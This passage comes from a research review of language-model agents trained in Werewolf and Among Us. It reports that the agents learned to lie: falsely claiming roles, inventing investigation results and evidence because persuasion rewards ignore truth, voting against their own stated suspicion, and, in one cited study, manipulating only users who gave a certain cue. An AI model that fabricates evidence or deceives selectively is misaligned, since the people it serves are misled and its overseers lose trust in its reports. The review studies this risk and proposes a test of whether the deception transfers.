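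The last column of the table matters most for what the agent learns to do. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) uses a frozen language model to score each message by how likely it makes a favorable reply from the next player. This takes little compute because it needs no complete games, but it rewards false messages as readily as true ones. Zhang and colleagues' prompting experiment suggests that persuasion without good judgment can hurt the persuader's own side. Villages played by untrained Qwen3-4B won 21 percent of their games. They won 12 percent when the prompt asked only for a plan to influence others, and 34 percent when it also asked for explicit beliefs about the roles. Four other models didn't show the drop, so it may be specific to Qwen3-4B.

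*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, who wins by being voted out and so tries to look guilty. This would mislead an agent trained to vote for whoever looks suspicious, because a player who correctly detects the Jester's deception and helps vote it out loses.

### What the agents learned about lying

Agents on the hidden side became better at deceiving other players. In Xu, Gu and colleagues' first training cycle, the Werewolf sometimes gave away its role by accident in its speeches. In later cycles it stopped doing this and began to claim to be the Seer and invent investigation results, or to defend its partner by steering suspicion towards somebody else. Ye and colleagues measured deception by its effect on opponents. When their trained model played the Werewolves, GPT-4o's Witch poisoned more of her own side and its Guard protected more Werewolves than when the imitation model played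 them. In Among Us, imposters learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse their accusers, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to go along with the imposters.

The crewmates' lies are more surprising, since their side wins when the imposter is exposed. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever would convince the others to eject the right player. They do this because the reward doesn't depend on whether their evidence is real. In the example above, Green earns 0.6 for the report about Red as long as Red is the imposter, even if Green saw nothing. Small models are also poor at recalling what they saw, and the team couldn't tell how much of the made-up evidence would disappear with a larger model.

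An agent can also act against what it says. In one printed game with three players left, Purple twice names Pink, the actual imposter, while Pink accuses the innocent Orange. Orange is then ejected by two votes to one. The team's caption credits Pink with convincing the other crewmate, so Purple apparently voted against its own stated suspicion. The speaking reward doesn't discourage this, because it scores a message by its effect on everyone's private beliefs, regardless of how the speaker votes.

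An accusation also affects what others think of the accuser. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures observers' beliefs about both players before and after each accusation in Werewolf, and notes that earlier work mostly scored agents by wins and losses. Sarkar and colleagues' reward comes closer than most to measuring these beliefs, but it depends only on how much the others suspect the real imposter. If Green's invented sighting makes the others distrust Green, the reward changes only to the extent that they suspect Red less.

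### Does the skill, or the lying, carry over?

These studies mostly test transfer within the games. Sarkar and colleagues changed the map, the number of tasks and the number of players, and found no unexpected drops in performance. Ye and colleagues replaced the Guard with a Hunter, who can shoot another player on leaving the game, and report that their model continued to perform exceptionally well. Its average win rate was 56.3 percent, the highest of the seven models, but GPT-4o's was 56.0 percent. In direct games against GPT-4o, the trained model won 65 percent with the Guard and 46 percent with the Hunter, so changing one role out of nine removed its advantage over a model without this training. Each figure comes from 100 games, so the drop is probably real.

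Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success against other language models doesn't establish success with people, who may interpret confidence and uncertainty differently. Xu and colleagues' 2023 agent did play competitively among people it hadn't trained with, though much of its play came from a language model that training did not change.

A more important question is whether the lying spreads beyond the game. Ye and colleagues argue that bluffing in Werewolf, like bluffing in poker, is fundamentally different from real-world deception, and that developers should keep it confined to games. Their argument is about what bluffing means to the players, so it doesn't settle how the training affects the model, which uses the same weights to play a Werewolf and to answer a customer. Sarkar and colleagues consider the claims their crewmates made up potentially dangerous outside the game. Xu, Yu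 and colleagues point to a possible benefit, since their agents got better at recognizing deception as well as practising it.

Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate only the users whose profiles or messages gave the right cue, so a model could likewise learn to lie only when the prompt describes a game. But the crewmates learned to invent evidence because they were rewarded for convincing others of something true, so the same habit could appear in ordinary tasks with that kind of reward, such as selling a good product or arguing for a sound policy.

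The experiments reported by Sarkar and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues don't test whether game training makes a model more deceptive outside the game. Abdulhai and colleagues' house-sale task would be a convenient test, because it measures how far a buyer's beliefs move from the facts. A researcher could run it with the same prompt on a model before and after game training, and compare a model trained only as a crewmate or villager with one trained only as an imposter or Werewolf. If the crewmate model also misled the buyer more than the untrained model did, the cause would be the reward for persuasion, since the crewmate's role doesn't call for lying.
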